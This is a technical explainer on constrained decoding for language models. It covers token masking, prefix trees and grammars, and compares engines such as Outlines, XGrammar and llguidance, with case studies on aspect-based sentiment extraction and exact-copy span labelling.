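# Constrained decoding for language models: label sets, text copied from the input, and the limits of the guarantee

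## How a decoder is confined to permitted outputs

In constrained decoding, a language model generates text while a program blocks, at every step, any continuation that would take the output outside a permitted set. The set may be a fixed list of categories, the phrases that occur in an input text, or the outputs that fit a schema, which is a formal description of an output's fields, types and permitted values. Constrained decoding is also called guided decoding or structured decoding, according to the developers of vLLM, an open-source program for running language models.

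Constrained decoding matters most when another program reads the output. A billing system that expects one of three words can't handle a chatty preamble or stray comma that a person would ignore. According to Guidance's *llg go brrr*, an account by the makers of one of the main engines, Microsoft's Guidance library popularised the technique in 2023, and OpenAI brought it to many more users in August 2024 with a feature called Structured Outputs. The technique guarantees only the output's form, so an output can satisfy every constraint and still be wrong for the input.

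### Tokens, probabilities and a choice

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are often words or parts of words. In an example from Guidance, a tokenizer for Meta's Llama models splits `{"question":"THE ULTIMATE","answer":42}`, a 39-byte line of JSON, into 12 tokens. JSON is a format that programs commonly use to exchange records. The word "answer" is one token, "ULTIMATE" is three, and the opening brace and the quotation mark after it together form one. A model's vocabulary typically contains between 32,000 and 256,000 tokens. Rules about outputs apply to characters, but the model generates tokens, whose boundaries may not match those in the rules. Much of the engineering described below deals with this mismatch.

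Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. A decoder then picks one token. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities, with a temperature setting that makes the draw more or less random. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of decoding methods, notes that the greedy choice is best only for the current step, so it can miss a likely sentence that begins with a less likely word. The decoder appends its pick to the text and repeats the procedure, without checking any list of acceptable answers, until the model produces a special token that marks the end of the answer.

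### One masked step

Constrained decoding adds one operation to the loop, between computing the probabilities and choosing. A program works out which tokens could come next without breaking the rule; this list of permitted tokens is the mask. It sets the probability of every other token to zero, rescales the rest so that they sum to one again, and lets the decoder choose as before, greedily or by sampling. In the notation of Xu and Bouyarmane (2026), in *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets*, with the denominator written out:

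$$p_c(y_t \mid y_{<t}) = \frac{p(y_t \mid y_{<t})\cdot \mathbf{1}[y_t \in A(y_{<t})]}{Z(y_{<t})}, \qquad Z(y_{<t}) = \sum_{v \in A(y_{<t})} p(v \mid y_{<t})$$

Here $y_{<t}$ is the output so far, $p$ is the model's probability for the next token $y_t$, and $A(y_{<t})$ is the set of permitted tokens. The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals one for a permitted token and zero for any other. The denominator $Z$ is the permitted probability, the total probability the model gave to permitted tokens before masking (some papers call it feasible mass). Since the formula divides the probability of every permitted token by $Z$, those probabilities keep the same proportions to one another, as Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2024) also point out in *XGrammar*.

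Suppose a model must classify the sentiment of a product review as "negative", "positive" or "neutral". This fixed list of permitted answers is the label set. Suppose also that each label is a single token, and that the model puts half its probability on "mixed", which is not in the set.

| Next token | Model's probability | After the mask | A more lopsided case | After the mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
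| mixed | 0.50 | 0 | 0.98 | 0 |
| negative | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.012 | 0.60 |
| positive | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.006 | 0.30 |
| neutral | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.002 | 0.10 |

In the first case $Z$ is 0.50, so the probability of each permitted label doubles. Greedy decoding returns "negative", and sampling returns it 60 percent of the time. "Negative" remains twice as probable as "positive" after masking. But the output no longer shows the answer that the model rated highest, and the 0.60 looks like moderate confidence in a label to which the model had given 0.30. In the right-hand columns, the model put 98 percent on "mixed", yet the masked probabilities are identical to those in the first case. Anyone who sees only the output cannot tell the two cases apart.

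Decoding software can record $Z$, the total probability the model gave to the permitted tokens before masking, if someone writes it to do so. Cook and Song (2026), in *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers*, tested eleven openly available models as text classifiers and stored, for each token in a label, both its probability over the whole vocabulary and its share among the permitted alternatives. When they let the models answer freely, some replies opened with a bullet point, the word "Answer:" or formatting marks. A low $Z$ may therefore mean that the mask removed a different layout of the same answer rather than a different answer.

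The example also simplifies by treating a label as one token, when most labels take several. Masking invalid tokens at each step is not quite the same as restricting the model's distribution over whole answers to the valid ones, and the difference matters when labels begin with the same words.

### Finding the permitted tokens

A list of labels fits naturally in a prefix tree, or trie, where labels with the same opening share a path. Xu and Bouyarmane give an example with three labels: `medical_billing`, `medical_coding` and `medical_records`. In their toy vocabulary, the only permitted first token is "medical". At the second step, the mask permits "_bill", "_cod" and "_rec", and the model chooses among them. After "_bill", only "ing" is permitted, so the formula gives it probability one, whatever probability the model originally assigned. At the end of a path, the decoder forces the end-of-answer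 token. *GRAFT* (2026), which retrieves scientific papers by generating their identifiers, describes this step explicitly. If one label is the opening of another, as `get` is of `get_user`, the tree permits both stopping and continuing at that point.

Many tokens in a long label can be forced, meaning that the label set permits only one token at that point. On Banking77, a set of bank customers' questions with 77 labels, Cook and Song cut the decoding steps needed to score every label by 96 percent when they evaluated only the points where labels diverge.

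Dates and prices have too many valid strings to list, but they follow patterns that a regular expression can describe and a finite-state machine can check. The machine has a fixed number of states, a rule for moving between them as each character arrives, and a subset of states in which the text may stop. Willard and Louf (2023), in *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models*, illustrate this with a pattern for decimal numbers and a vocabulary of five tokens: "A", ".", "42", ".2" and "1". At the start the mask blocks only "A". If the decoder picks ".2", the number already has its decimal point, so the mask also blocks "." and ".2", leaving "42" and "1". If it picks "1" instead, only "A" stays blocked. Because the permitted tokens depend only on the state, Willard and Louf go through the vocabulary once in advance and store the permitted tokens for every state, so the decoder can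 look up the mask during generation.

*Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation* (2025) defines a permitted token as one that leads to a live state, meaning a state from which some acceptable ending is still reachable. This keeps the decoder out of dead ends, which it could still reach if it checked only that the text so far broke no rule.

Nested formats need more memory than a finite-state machine has. In JSON, a list may contain a record that contains another list, to any depth, and each closing bracket must match the most recent one still open. After `{"a":[1`, for example, the next bracket to close must be the square bracket, not the brace. A finite-state machine has a fixed number of states, so it can track nesting only down to some fixed depth. A grammar is a set of rules that defines exactly which strings are permitted, and it can describe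 unlimited nesting because its rules can refer to themselves. A pushdown automaton can check whether a string follows such a grammar. The version that Dong and colleagues use has one small finite-state machine for each rule, plus a stack that records where to resume when a rule is complete.

The stack can grow without limit, so a decoder cannot store a mask for every possible situation. XGrammar, an engine built by Dong and colleagues, avoids most of this problem by checking most tokens in advance. It can do so because whether a token is legal usually depends only on the top of the stack, that is, on the current position in the current rule. The exceptions are tokens that finish a rule and continue past it. With a JSON grammar and the Llama 3.1 vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, there were 1,134 exceptions, under 1 percent, and a further analysis of what may follow each rule reduced them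 to 120.

### The engines

Three prominent open-source engines differ in how much they prepare before generation. Outlines, which grew out of Willard and Louf's work, prepares everything in advance with finite-state machines. XGrammar does most of the work in advance and the rest during generation. Its successor, *XGrammar-2* (2026), keeps the stored masks but replaces the pushdown automaton with an Earley parser, which tracks every grammar rule the text so far might be in the middle of. llguidance also uses an Earley parser but stores almost nothing in advance. It arranges the vocabulary as a prefix tree, so that one illegal character rules out every token that begins the same way, and computes each mask during generation, in about 50 microseconds by Guidance's own measurement. OpenAI had moved its Structured Outputs to llguidance by May 2025.

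Constrained decoders trade preparation time against work per token. *Generating Structured Outputs from Language Models* (2025), a benchmark of about 10,000 real JSON schemas, measured typical preparation times of 3.5 to 8 seconds for Outlines on five collections of schemas, and a hundredth of a second or less for Guidance, which runs on llguidance. The benchmark comes from Microsoft, where llguidance originated, but Xu and Bouyarmane, who work at Amazon and have a rival method to promote, found the same pattern for a list of 1,000 labels. In their test, llguidance needed 3 milliseconds of preparation and 85 microseconds per mask, while XGrammar needed 75 milliseconds and 5.8 microseconds. Their own prefix tree took 33 milliseconds and 0.65 microseconds.

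Engines also differ in how much of a schema they enforce. *Generating Structured Outputs from Language Models* distinguishes the schemas that an engine accepts from those its outputs comply with. An engine may accept a schema but fail to enforce one of its conditions, and so allow an output that breaks it. The best engine in the comparison supported twice as many schemas as the worst. The commercial services covered few schemas but complied with nearly all that they accepted, apparently because their providers implement only the features they can enforce reliably. "Guaranteed valid" means valid under the rules that the engine implements, and only if the answer is completed. Token limits and refusals can still lead to invalid output.

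### Masking, asking and trying again

A simpler alternative to constrained decoding is to list the permitted answers in the prompt. An instruction such as "answer with red, blue or green" makes those words more likely but doesn't rule out other outputs. Red Hat engineers who work on vLLM give an example of the kind of reply that can result: "While I don't see color, I think green is a lovely option."

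When current models are only prompted, how often they answer outside the permitted set depends a good deal on the model and on how answers are scored. In Cook and Song's tests, the smallest version of Google's Gemma 4 gave an unusable answer 0.22 percent of the time and the largest 0.01 percent. Xu and Bouyarmane found far worse compliance. Prompting alone reached 95 percent valid labels in only eight of their 24 pairings of models and classification tasks. Some of the difference probably comes from Cook and Song's newer models, and some from their scoring, since they searched each plain-text reply for a label and so accepted replies with a preamble. Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, gave two strong models of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, between 50 and 3,000 worked examples of a task with 151 labels. Both still produced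 labels outside the set, though fewer as the number of examples grew.

A mask has little effect on accuracy when the model already keeps to the permitted outputs. Cook and Song measured an average accuracy of 72.4 percent for unconstrained answers and 72.3 percent for greedy decoding under a mask. If the model often strays from the permitted outputs, a mask can raise or lower accuracy. Xu and Bouyarmane found that it raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 48.8 to 56.8 percent on Banking77 but lowered it from 72.4 to 63.0 percent on CLINC150, a collection of requests to a digital assistant. The mask removed every unusable label in both cases.

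A mask works well with a prompt that lists the permitted labels, because the mask itself gives the model no information. Without the list, the model spreads its probability over many other words, and the decoder has to choose among labels that may have received little of it. Listing the labels in the prompt puts more of the probability on them before the mask is applied.

A third approach lets the model finish, checks the result, and on failure repairs it or tries again. *Metamodel-Guided LLM Decoding for Consistent DSL Generation* (2026) also distinguishes checks during decoding from checks afterwards. Checking the complete answer allows tests that no one knows how to express as a rule about the next token, but it can take more attempts. In the sentiment example, sampling yields a valid label half the time, so a valid answer takes two attempts on average; in the lopsided case it takes fifty.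 Greedy decoding would return "mixed" every time, so someone would have to change the prompt. For these single-token labels, sampling until an answer passes gives exactly the masked probabilities, 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, but it also leaves a record of the rejected answers. An engineer who saw forty-nine rejected answers of "mixed" would know that the label set lacks a category. With the mask, the first attempt produces "negative" and the error log stays empty.

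A decoder could also draw a token, discard it if it is illegal, and draw again. Guidance explains that engines avoid this because the model cannot start computing the next step until a legal token turns up, which in the worst case means trying every token in the vocabulary. An engine can instead compute a mask on the CPU while the GPU is still running the model, so the check adds almost no time.

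Masking requires access to the token probabilities, so Bertsch and colleagues could not apply it to Claude. Users of a commercial model depend on the provider to run the mask, within whatever limits the provider sets.

### Four errors under one name

Papers on constrained decoding often claim to prevent hallucination, but they define the word differently. Wang and colleagues use it for content that is plausible but factually incorrect. *Vectorizing the Trie* (2026), which is about recommending items by generating their identifiers, uses it for identifiers that match no item in the catalogue or match an item the operator does not want to show. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues, 2026) uses it for arguments that a web service does not accept. A method can eliminate the last two kinds of hallucination without reducing the first.

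An example helps separate four errors. Suppose a review of a phone released in 2021 says, "The screen is superb, but the battery died within a week of the 2019 launch." The task is to label the sentiment towards the battery as positive, negative or neutral, copy the phrase that supports the label, and copy the launch date.

| Error | Example | Can a mask exclude it? |
|---|---|---|
| Invented label | "very negative" | Yes, with a mask built from the label set |
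| Invented text | "poor battery life", given as the reviewer's words | Yes, with a mask built from the review |
| Real label or phrase, wrong for this input | "positive", or "The screen is superb" as the support | No |
| Faithful to the source, false in the world | "2019" | No |

The first two are violations of form. A program can decide character by character whether a string is in a list, or occurs as a continuous stretch (a span) of a given text, so a mask can enforce either requirement. When Maninger and colleagues built masks from the published specifications of web services, illegal addresses, methods and arguments fell to zero. They had to measure separately whether each call did what the task required. That also improved greatly, but a legal call can still request the wrong thing.

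Masking cannot prevent the third error. For a label set, the permitted tokens depend only on the list of labels and the output so far, not on the review, so a mask that permits "negative" for this review also permits "positive", as it does for every other review. When the output must be copied from the input, the mask does depend on the input, but only on its characters. It permits "The screen is superb" as well as the phrase about the battery, because both appear in the review. A rule that excluded the wrong label would have to contain the right one, which would make the model unnecessary.

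In their demonstration, Willard and Louf asked GPT-2, a small model from 2019, what year the linguist Noam Chomsky was born. Without a constraint, it produced a rambling answer that mentioned 1895 and a place near Paris. With a pattern that permits only years from 1900 to 1999, it answered 1952. The pattern permits the correct year, 1928, but does not favor it over the other 99. The constrained answer is no more accurate than the rambling one, though it looks more like a database entry.

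Such errors can make up most of the output. On Banking77, the small model Qwen3-1.7B, working from the prompt alone, produced a valid label for 6.6 percent of Xu and Bouyarmane's test questions and the right label for 4.8 percent. The mask made every label valid and 24.8 percent of them right. For every hundred questions, it turned about 20 of the roughly 93 unusable answers into correct labels and the other 73 or so into valid but wrong ones. Accuracy improved, but a program can detect an unusable label and pass the question to a person, and it has no such signal for a label that is valid but wrong.

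The fourth error remains even when the copying is perfect. If the reviewer got the launch year wrong, a decoder whose mask allows only the reviewer's words will copy "2019" exactly and cannot output the correct "2021", which does not appear in the review. Catching the mistake requires checking the year against another source.

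## Sentiment extraction with fixed categories and phrases from the sentence

The simplest form of sentiment analysis gives a whole review one label. Aspect-based sentiment analysis records each opinion separately, since a diner may praise the waiters and complain about the food. In the most detailed version, each opinion becomes a tuple of four elements. The aspect term is the word or phrase that names the thing judged, and the category is that thing's topic, chosen from a fixed list. The opinion term is the wording that expresses the judgement, and the polarity is positive, negative or neutral.

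*Prompting Is All You Need* (Hellwig, Donhauser and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "The wine list is excellent, but the service was slow." It yields two tuples: (wine list, drinks style, excellent, positive) and (service, service general, slow, negative). In another example, "Beautiful experience.", the reviewer praises a restaurant without mentioning it, so the aspect term is the placeholder NULL.

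The category and polarity must come from label sets that are the same for every review, while the two terms must be spans of the input sentence.

### Checking the answer and trying again

Without constraints, language models frequently return terms that do not occur in the sentence, or categories and polarities outside the list, according to Hellwig and colleagues. A term that does not occur in the sentence can still have the right meaning. Šmíd, Přibáň and Král (2026), in *Generative Models Enhanced by Sequence Labelling and Aspect-Code Switching*, trained models on English reviews and tested them on other languages. Some answers contained English words, such as "staff" where the French review had "personnel". A program that searched the review for "staff" would find nothing.

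Hellwig, Fehle and colleagues (2025), in *Do we still need Human Annotators?*, dealt with such errors after the model had finished its answer. They prompted Gemma 3, an open model from Google with 27 billion parameters, and ran four checks on each answer. It had to be a list of tuples in the right format, the polarity had to be one of the three, the category had to be on the list in the prompt, and both terms had to appear in the sentence exactly as the model wrote them. If an answer failed any check, the model tried again, for up to ten attempts in total. After ten failures, the program recorded an empty list.

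Retrying works worst on the sentences where the model most often gives invalid answers. If only one answer in ten is valid for a sentence, all ten attempts fail about 35 percent of the time. The sentence then gets an empty list, which means that the reviewer expressed no opinion. Hellwig, Fehle and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-an-Annotator*, still used this procedure when they labeled reviews with Gemma 3 to train much smaller models. There, ten failures in a row can turn a sentence that expresses an opinion into a training example labeled as having none.

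According to Hellwig and colleagues, Bai and colleagues (2024) instead replaced any term missing from the sentence with a null value. "Staff" would then be recorded as if the review named nobody. With this repair and a JSON output format, scores improved for prompts without worked examples but not for prompts with them.

An answer can also pass every check and still be open to dispute. The 2025 study illustrates its method with five valid answers to "It has great sushi and even better service". Four put the sushi under "food quality" and one under "food general". Three give the opinion of the service as "better" and two as "even better".

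### One grammar per sentence

A mask can enforce the same four requirements during generation. *MvP* (Gou, Guo and Yang, 2023) had already used one for this task, with a small model trained for it. The decoder tracked which element the model was writing and permitted only the sentence's own tokens for the two terms, the category names for the category, and three words for the polarity. As the paper describes it, the mask does not enforce the order of the sentence's tokens within a term, so "cold staff" would pass even if the two words were far apart in the review.

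LLM-MvP, the system that Hellwig and colleagues presented in May 2026, closes this gap by listing whole phrases. For each sentence, a program splits the text at spaces, punctuation marks and hyphens, at capital letters inside a word, and where ordinary Latin characters meet others such as accented letters. It then lists every unbroken run of the resulting pieces. Matching is case-sensitive, so "The" and "the" count as different phrases. The program writes the list into a grammar, which XGrammar enforces. With the elements in one fixed order, the grammar looks like this:

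```
output   →  [ tuple ( , tuple )* ]
tuple    →  ( aspect , category , opinion , polarity )
aspect   →  any phrase from the sentence | NULL
category →  any category in the dataset's list
opinion  →  any phrase from the sentence
polarity →  positive | negative | neutral
```

The vertical bar separates alternatives, and the asterisk means that any number of further tuples may follow. The phrases come from the sentence, so each sentence needs its own grammar.

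The grammar allows NULL only as an aspect term. This suits the benchmark data, where, as Hellwig and colleagues note, every four-part annotation includes an opinion term. It would work less well for a review like "We waited an hour for our drinks", which is a complaint with no opinion term, so the model would have to present some other phrase as one. The grammar also requires at least one tuple, so the model has to produce an opinion for "We went there on a Tuesday", even though the reviewer expressed none.

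Listing every phrase is practical because the inputs are short. A sentence of $n$ words has $n(n+1)/2$ phrases, so a 15-word sentence, about the average in these datasets, has 120. A 300-word review would have 45,150, though some copying algorithms work without listing them.

### 74,520 legal tuples

Take the sentence "The pasta was cold but the staff were kind". It has nine phrases of one word, eight of two words, and so on down to the single phrase of nine words, 45 in all. NULL brings the number of possible aspect terms to 46. With 12 categories, as many as occur in one of the restaurant test sets, the number of legal tuples is

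$$46 \times 12 \times 45 \times 3 = 74{,}520.$$

Two of them are correct: (pasta, food quality, cold, negative) and (staff, service general, kind, positive). The rest include nonsense such as (but, service general, The pasta was, neutral), as well as (staff, food quality, cold, negative), which is wrong but plausible.

The decoder can produce that tuple without breaking a rule. The mask first allows any phrase or NULL, and the model writes "staff". The mask then allows the 12 categories, the same 12 that would have followed "pasta", and the model writes "food quality". For the opinion term, all 45 phrases are available again, and the model writes "cold". Finally, it picks "negative" from the three polarities. The grammar has a separate rule for each element but none for how the elements relate, so the number of possible tuples is the product of the number of options for each element.

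Every element of this wrong tuple also appears in a correct one. Freely mixing the elements of the two correct tuples gives $2^4 = 16$ combinations. The grammar accepts all 16, but 14 are wrong.

A stricter grammar could exclude some bad tuples. For example, a rule against using the same phrase as both aspect and opinion would remove 1,620 of them. However, no list of words can determine that "cold" describes the staff and not the pasta in "The staff were cold but the pasta was good".

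Šmíd and colleagues analysed errors manually by comparing their models' answers with the correct labels for 100 test examples in each language, on a three-part version of the task that leaves out the opinion term. The models made the most errors on aspect terms, missing some and giving others with a word too many or too few. They also confused similar categories, such as "food quality" and "food style_options", and labelled mild opinions as positive or negative when the annotators had chosen neutral. A mask like LLM-MvP's would block the English "staff" in a French review, but it would permit all these other errors.

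### Scores when every answer is valid

LLM-MvP uses Gemma 4, an open model with 31 billion parameters. It runs the model 24 times on each sentence, once for each possible order of the four elements. The order matters because the model writes from left to right, so a mistake in the first element affects the later ones. LLM-MvP keeps the 17 answers with the lowest average entropy, where the model's probabilities were most concentrated on a few tokens, and returns the tuples that occur in more than half of those answers. If no tuple has a majority, it returns an empty list, which the grammar does not allow in a single run.

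Hellwig and colleagues tested the system on sentences from two sets of restaurant reviews (Rest15 and Rest16) and from reviews of airlines, hotels and Coursera's online courses. The prompt contained 0, 10, 50 or 100 worked examples. They scored the results by F1, which combines precision (the share of returned tuples that are correct) and recall (the share of correct tuples that the system found) on a scale from 0 to 100. All the prompted systems in their main comparison ran under a mask, so the scores measure the error that remains when the output is always valid.

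LLM-MvP still returned many wrong tuples, all of which satisfied the grammar. Averaged over the four prompt sizes, its F1 for four-part tuples was 54.32 on Rest16, 49.44 on the airline reviews, 46.89 on Rest15, 46.48 on the hotel reviews and 24.67 on Coursera. Average precision was 55.94 on Rest16 and 27.24 on Coursera, so about 44 percent of the tuples returned for Rest16 and 73 percent of those for Coursera were wrong.

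Some of these errors are small. A tuple counts as correct only if all four elements match the annotation exactly, so "even better" in place of "better" makes the whole tuple wrong. With 100 examples in the prompt, leaving out the opinion term raised F1 on the same test sentences from 58.45 to 70.11 for the airline reviews, from 55.11 to 68.38 for the hotel reviews and from 32.09 to 49.12 for Coursera. Even then, many of the remaining tuples were wrong in their aspect, category or polarity.

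When Hellwig and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 4 on the full training sets, it scored only 1.4 to 6 points higher on four-part tuples than LLM-MvP did with 100 examples, so prompting isn't the main obstacle either. On Coursera, the fine-tuned model reached only 33.66 after training on 1,400 annotated sentences. The number of categories doesn't explain that low score, since the hotel data have more.

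### The same system without the mask

The main comparison cannot show what the mask contributed, because no prompted system in it ran without one. In a separate test, however, Hellwig and colleagues switched off LLM-MvP's mask and kept the vote. Averaging their F1 scores over the five datasets gives:

| Examples in the prompt | Four-part tuples, no mask | Four-part tuples, mask | Three-part tuples, no mask | Three-part tuples, mask |
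|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23.1 | 29.2 | 37.0 | 38.0 |
| 10 | 44.2 | 45.1 | 58.3 | 59.7 |
| 50 | 50.0 | 50.5 | 63.9 | 64.9 |
| 100 | 52.3 | 52.6 | 65.4 | 66.6 |

For four-part tuples, the mask added six points when the prompt had no examples and less than one point when it had ten or more. Worked examples show the model the format, the category names and how to copy terms exactly, so they probably prevent many of the errors that the mask would otherwise block. The six-point gain seems to come mostly from the opinion term, since three-part tuples, which lack it, gained only one point under the same conditions. On four-part tuples, LLM-MvP scored slightly better without the mask on Rest16 with 50 examples (59.94 against 59.65) and on Coursera with 100 (32.87 against 32.09), but these differences are too small to be good evidence either way.

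The vote may hide part of the mask's effect, because it discards any tuple with an invented category unless most of the 17 answers contain that tuple. A system that runs the model only once has no such filter and might gain more from a mask, but Hellwig and colleagues did not test a single-run system without the mask.

With 100 examples, a single masked run averaged 48.0 on four-part tuples, while voting reached 52.3 without a mask and 52.6 with one. Voting thus added far more than the mask did, probably because it can also remove tuples that the mask allows but the model produces in only some of the orders. However, voting with LLM-MvP used about 25 times as much energy per sentence as a single run.

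Hellwig and colleagues did not try retries on Gemma 4, so it is less clear how a mask compares with checking and retrying. The nearest comparison is between two systems that each combined five answers by voting. On four-part tuples, Gemma 3 with retries, whose scores appear in *LLM-as-an-Annotator*, averaged 26.5 without examples and 37.0 with ten. Gemma 4 with a mask averaged 24.4 without examples and 43.2 with ten. Because the model changed along with the method, neither difference can be attributed to the mask. The mask certainly avoids the repeated attempts and the empty lists that followed ten failures.

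## Span labelling that copies the input exactly

LLM-MvP's grammar, with its list of phrases from the sentence, guarantees that an extracted phrase occurs in the review, but it doesn't record where. This guarantee is enough for counting complaints about the food, but a program that blacks out names or underlines grammatical errors needs the exact characters at which each phrase begins and ends. Span labelling means finding such stretches of text and giving each a label from a fixed set. *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models* (Semin, Dušek and Kasner, 2026) represents the answer as a set of triples $(b, e, c)$, which give each span's beginning, end and category.

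Older models such as BERT attach a label to every token they read, so each label has a position in the input. A generative model only produces text, which a program then has to match to the input. Suppose the task is to find people and places in "Paris Hilton left Paris." The model correctly labels "Paris" as a place, and the program searches the sentence for that word. The first match is inside the person's name, so the program marks the wrong characters even though the label is in the label set and the phrase occurs in the input.

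### Copying, counting and repeated phrases

Models also change the text they copy. Semin and colleagues note that models correct typos, alter capital letters and even amend factual mistakes. One of their test sentences mentions "the mayor of Saint - Gaudens", with spaces around the hyphen because the dataset separates punctuation from words. Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, returned "Saint-Gaudens". That is the usual spelling, but the string does not occur in the input, so a search for it fails.

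Longer passages give a model more chances to make a mistake. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Copying Is Hard*, asked models to reproduce clauses from contracts, evidence from scientific articles, snippets of code and random keys. Three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters returned exactly the right text 52 percent of the time on average. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the strongest of three larger models in the test, scored 56 percent on the contracts. Some errors were changes in the middle of a span, such as "Ipv" for "IPv" in a key. In others, the model copied past the end of the passage or stopped too early. The contract scores also depend on whether the model chose the right clause and wrote it in JSON. Training on the task raised the small models' contract scores from at most 19 percent to at least 90 percent, so much of the initial failure was probably due to unfamiliarity with the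 task's requirements.

Repetition makes copying harder. A model could find each token by its position in the source, or it could find where the preceding few tokens appear in the source and write whatever comes next there. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, argue that models mix the two methods, and that the second fails when the same few tokens occur in many places. They tested models on deliberately repetitive strings, such as long runs of two symbols or readings from a periodic wave. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all made more errors on longer strings, where accuracy was often well below 50 percent, and on strings with more exact repetitions. Ordinary prose would cause far fewer errors, but tables and logs may be closer to the test strings.

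A model could give a span's character positions instead of copying its text, but it processes text as tokens, which don't show how many characters they contain. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) gave eight open models a text of 200 to 500 words with a start and an end position, and asked for the characters in between. The best result was 6.75 percent, although most of the larger models scored at least 90 percent on simpler tasks such as counting the characters in a single word. In *CharBench* (2025), models were also worse at giving a letter's position than at counting its occurrences.

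When a phrase appears more than once in the input, the model can also output the number of the occurrence, such as 2 for the second "Paris". This again requires counting, but only occurrences of that phrase, which is easier when there are few.

### Tagging, indexing and matching

Semin and colleagues sort the existing methods into three families. In tagging, the model writes out the whole input and puts marks around the spans. In indexing, it gives the spans' positions as numbers. In matching, it lists the phrases, and a program searches the input for them. The table shows how each would handle "Turing was born in London." The last column estimates the answer's length in characters for an input of $n$ characters with $m$ spans of average length $\bar{l}$.

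| Method | Answer | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Tagging | `<entity type="PER">Turing</entity> was born in <entity type="LOC">London</entity>.` | $n + 28m$ |
| Indexing | `[0:6] = PER`, `[19:25] = LOC` | $17m$ |
| Matching | `[{"text": "Turing", "label": "PER"}, {"text": "London", "label": "LOC"}]` | $13 + m(29 + \bar{l})$ |

The learner essays in the tests average 867 characters and contain about 14 errors of 4 characters each. By these formulas, tagging takes about 1,260 characters per essay, matching 480 and indexing 240.

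Indexing produced short answers, but it scored far below tagging. Semin and colleagues compute F1 over characters, which gives partial credit to a correctly labelled span with slightly wrong boundaries. On names of people, organisations and places, Llama 3.3 scored 82.8 with tagging and 27.7 with indexing. The indexing score rose to 70.0 when a program inserted the position before every word of the input, as in `236::jaký 241::typ` for a Czech sentence.

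Reasoning before the answer also helped. With indexing, the score of Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, rose from 19.1 to 69.8 once it could reason. It sometimes reasoned by numbering the characters one by one, and on some inputs it reached its token limit before answering.

To test repeated phrases, Semin and colleagues generated sequences of about 100 random English words and asked for only some occurrences of a pattern, such as those not preceded by "house". Llama 3.3 scored 48.5 when it listed the matching phrases and 86.5 when it also gave each one's occurrence number. For names and translation errors, where the same span rarely occurs twice, adding the number did not clearly help.

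### A rule built from each input

A context-free grammar written before the input is known cannot require the output to copy that input exactly. An input followed by an exact copy of itself is a string of the form $ww$, and Štulc and Drchal (2026) point out in *Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling* that no context-free grammar describes the set of all such strings. Context-free grammars are checked by pushdown automata, which store symbols on a stack and retrieve them in reverse order. A pushdown automaton can therefore check that a text is followed by its mirror image, much as closing brackets mirror opening ones, but it cannot check that the text is repeated in its original order.

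The problem is easy once the input is known, because the text $w$ is then a fixed string and a finite-state machine with one state per position can check the copy. A program only has to build a new machine for each input, as LLM-MvP built a new grammar for each sentence.

Several earlier systems worked this way. Štulc and Drchal mention GENRE, a 2021 system that copied a text under a mask while marking the entities in it. They add that GENRE and the systems most similar to it all used models trained for the task and worked with whole tokens.

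García Ferrero (2024), in *Cross-lingual Transfer for Low-Resource Natural Language Processing*, used such a mask with models that were trained to tag names in English sentences and then given sentences in African languages. At each step the mask permitted the next word of the input, an opening tag if none was open, or a closing tag if the span already contained a word. Without the mask, the models switched to English or broke words apart. For example, mT0-XL, a multilingual model with 3.7 billion parameters, changed "Kaliforni" to "California". The mask raised mT0-XL's average F1 from 59.8 to 65.7, and its F1 in isiZulu from 39.2 to 66.7.

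Most of this gain came from keeping words whole. The scoring compared labels word by word, so writing "California" for "Kaliforni" did not lower the score, but splitting a word shifted every label after it. In isiZulu, the model had split "waseThekwini" into "wase" and "Thekwini" and tagged only the second part as a place. García Ferrero remarks that this separation might even be desirable, though the model usually made it in the wrong place. His mask copies whole words, so it prevents useful splits as well as wrong ones.

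Kumar, Paturi and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, applied the same idea to conversation transcripts that assign some words to the wrong speaker. In "how are you i am good", for example, the speaker probably changes after "you". Their decoder can write only the next word of the transcript or a speaker label. They compared this constraint with letting the model write freely and then transferring its speaker labels to the original words. Both methods preserve the original wording, so their outputs can differ only in the speaker labels. With the same model and format, the constraint gave fewer speaker errors on all five sets of test calls. Wrong speakers contributed 2.49 percentage points to the error rate instead of 2.88 on one set, and 4.01 instead of 5.09 on another. A specialised correction model still did better than every version of SEAL on two of the five sets.

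### LogitMatch

LogitMatch, which Semin and colleagues introduced in January 2026, adds a mask to matching and needs no training. The model writes a JSON list of records, each with a `text` field for the phrase and a `label` field that accepts only valid labels. For the phrase, the decoder moves through three modes:

1. In default mode, the model writes without the copying rule, until it opens the value of a `text` field.
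2. In select mode, which lasts for one token, the mask permits only tokens that occur in the input. The model's choice becomes the start of the span.
3. In copy mode, the mask permits the next token of the input or a closing quotation mark. Each copied token moves the permitted position one step forward. The quotation mark ends the span and returns the decoder to default mode.

In the sentence about the mayor, the model opens a `text` field and selects "Saint". Without copy mode, Llama 3.3 continues with a hyphen. In copy mode the next character has to be a space, so the mask blocks the bare hyphen and the model writes "Saint - Gaudens", which a search can find in the input. But the mask also permits a closing quotation mark directly after "Saint", and it would have permitted "mayor" as the first token, so the model could still have copied a phrase exactly and given the wrong answer.

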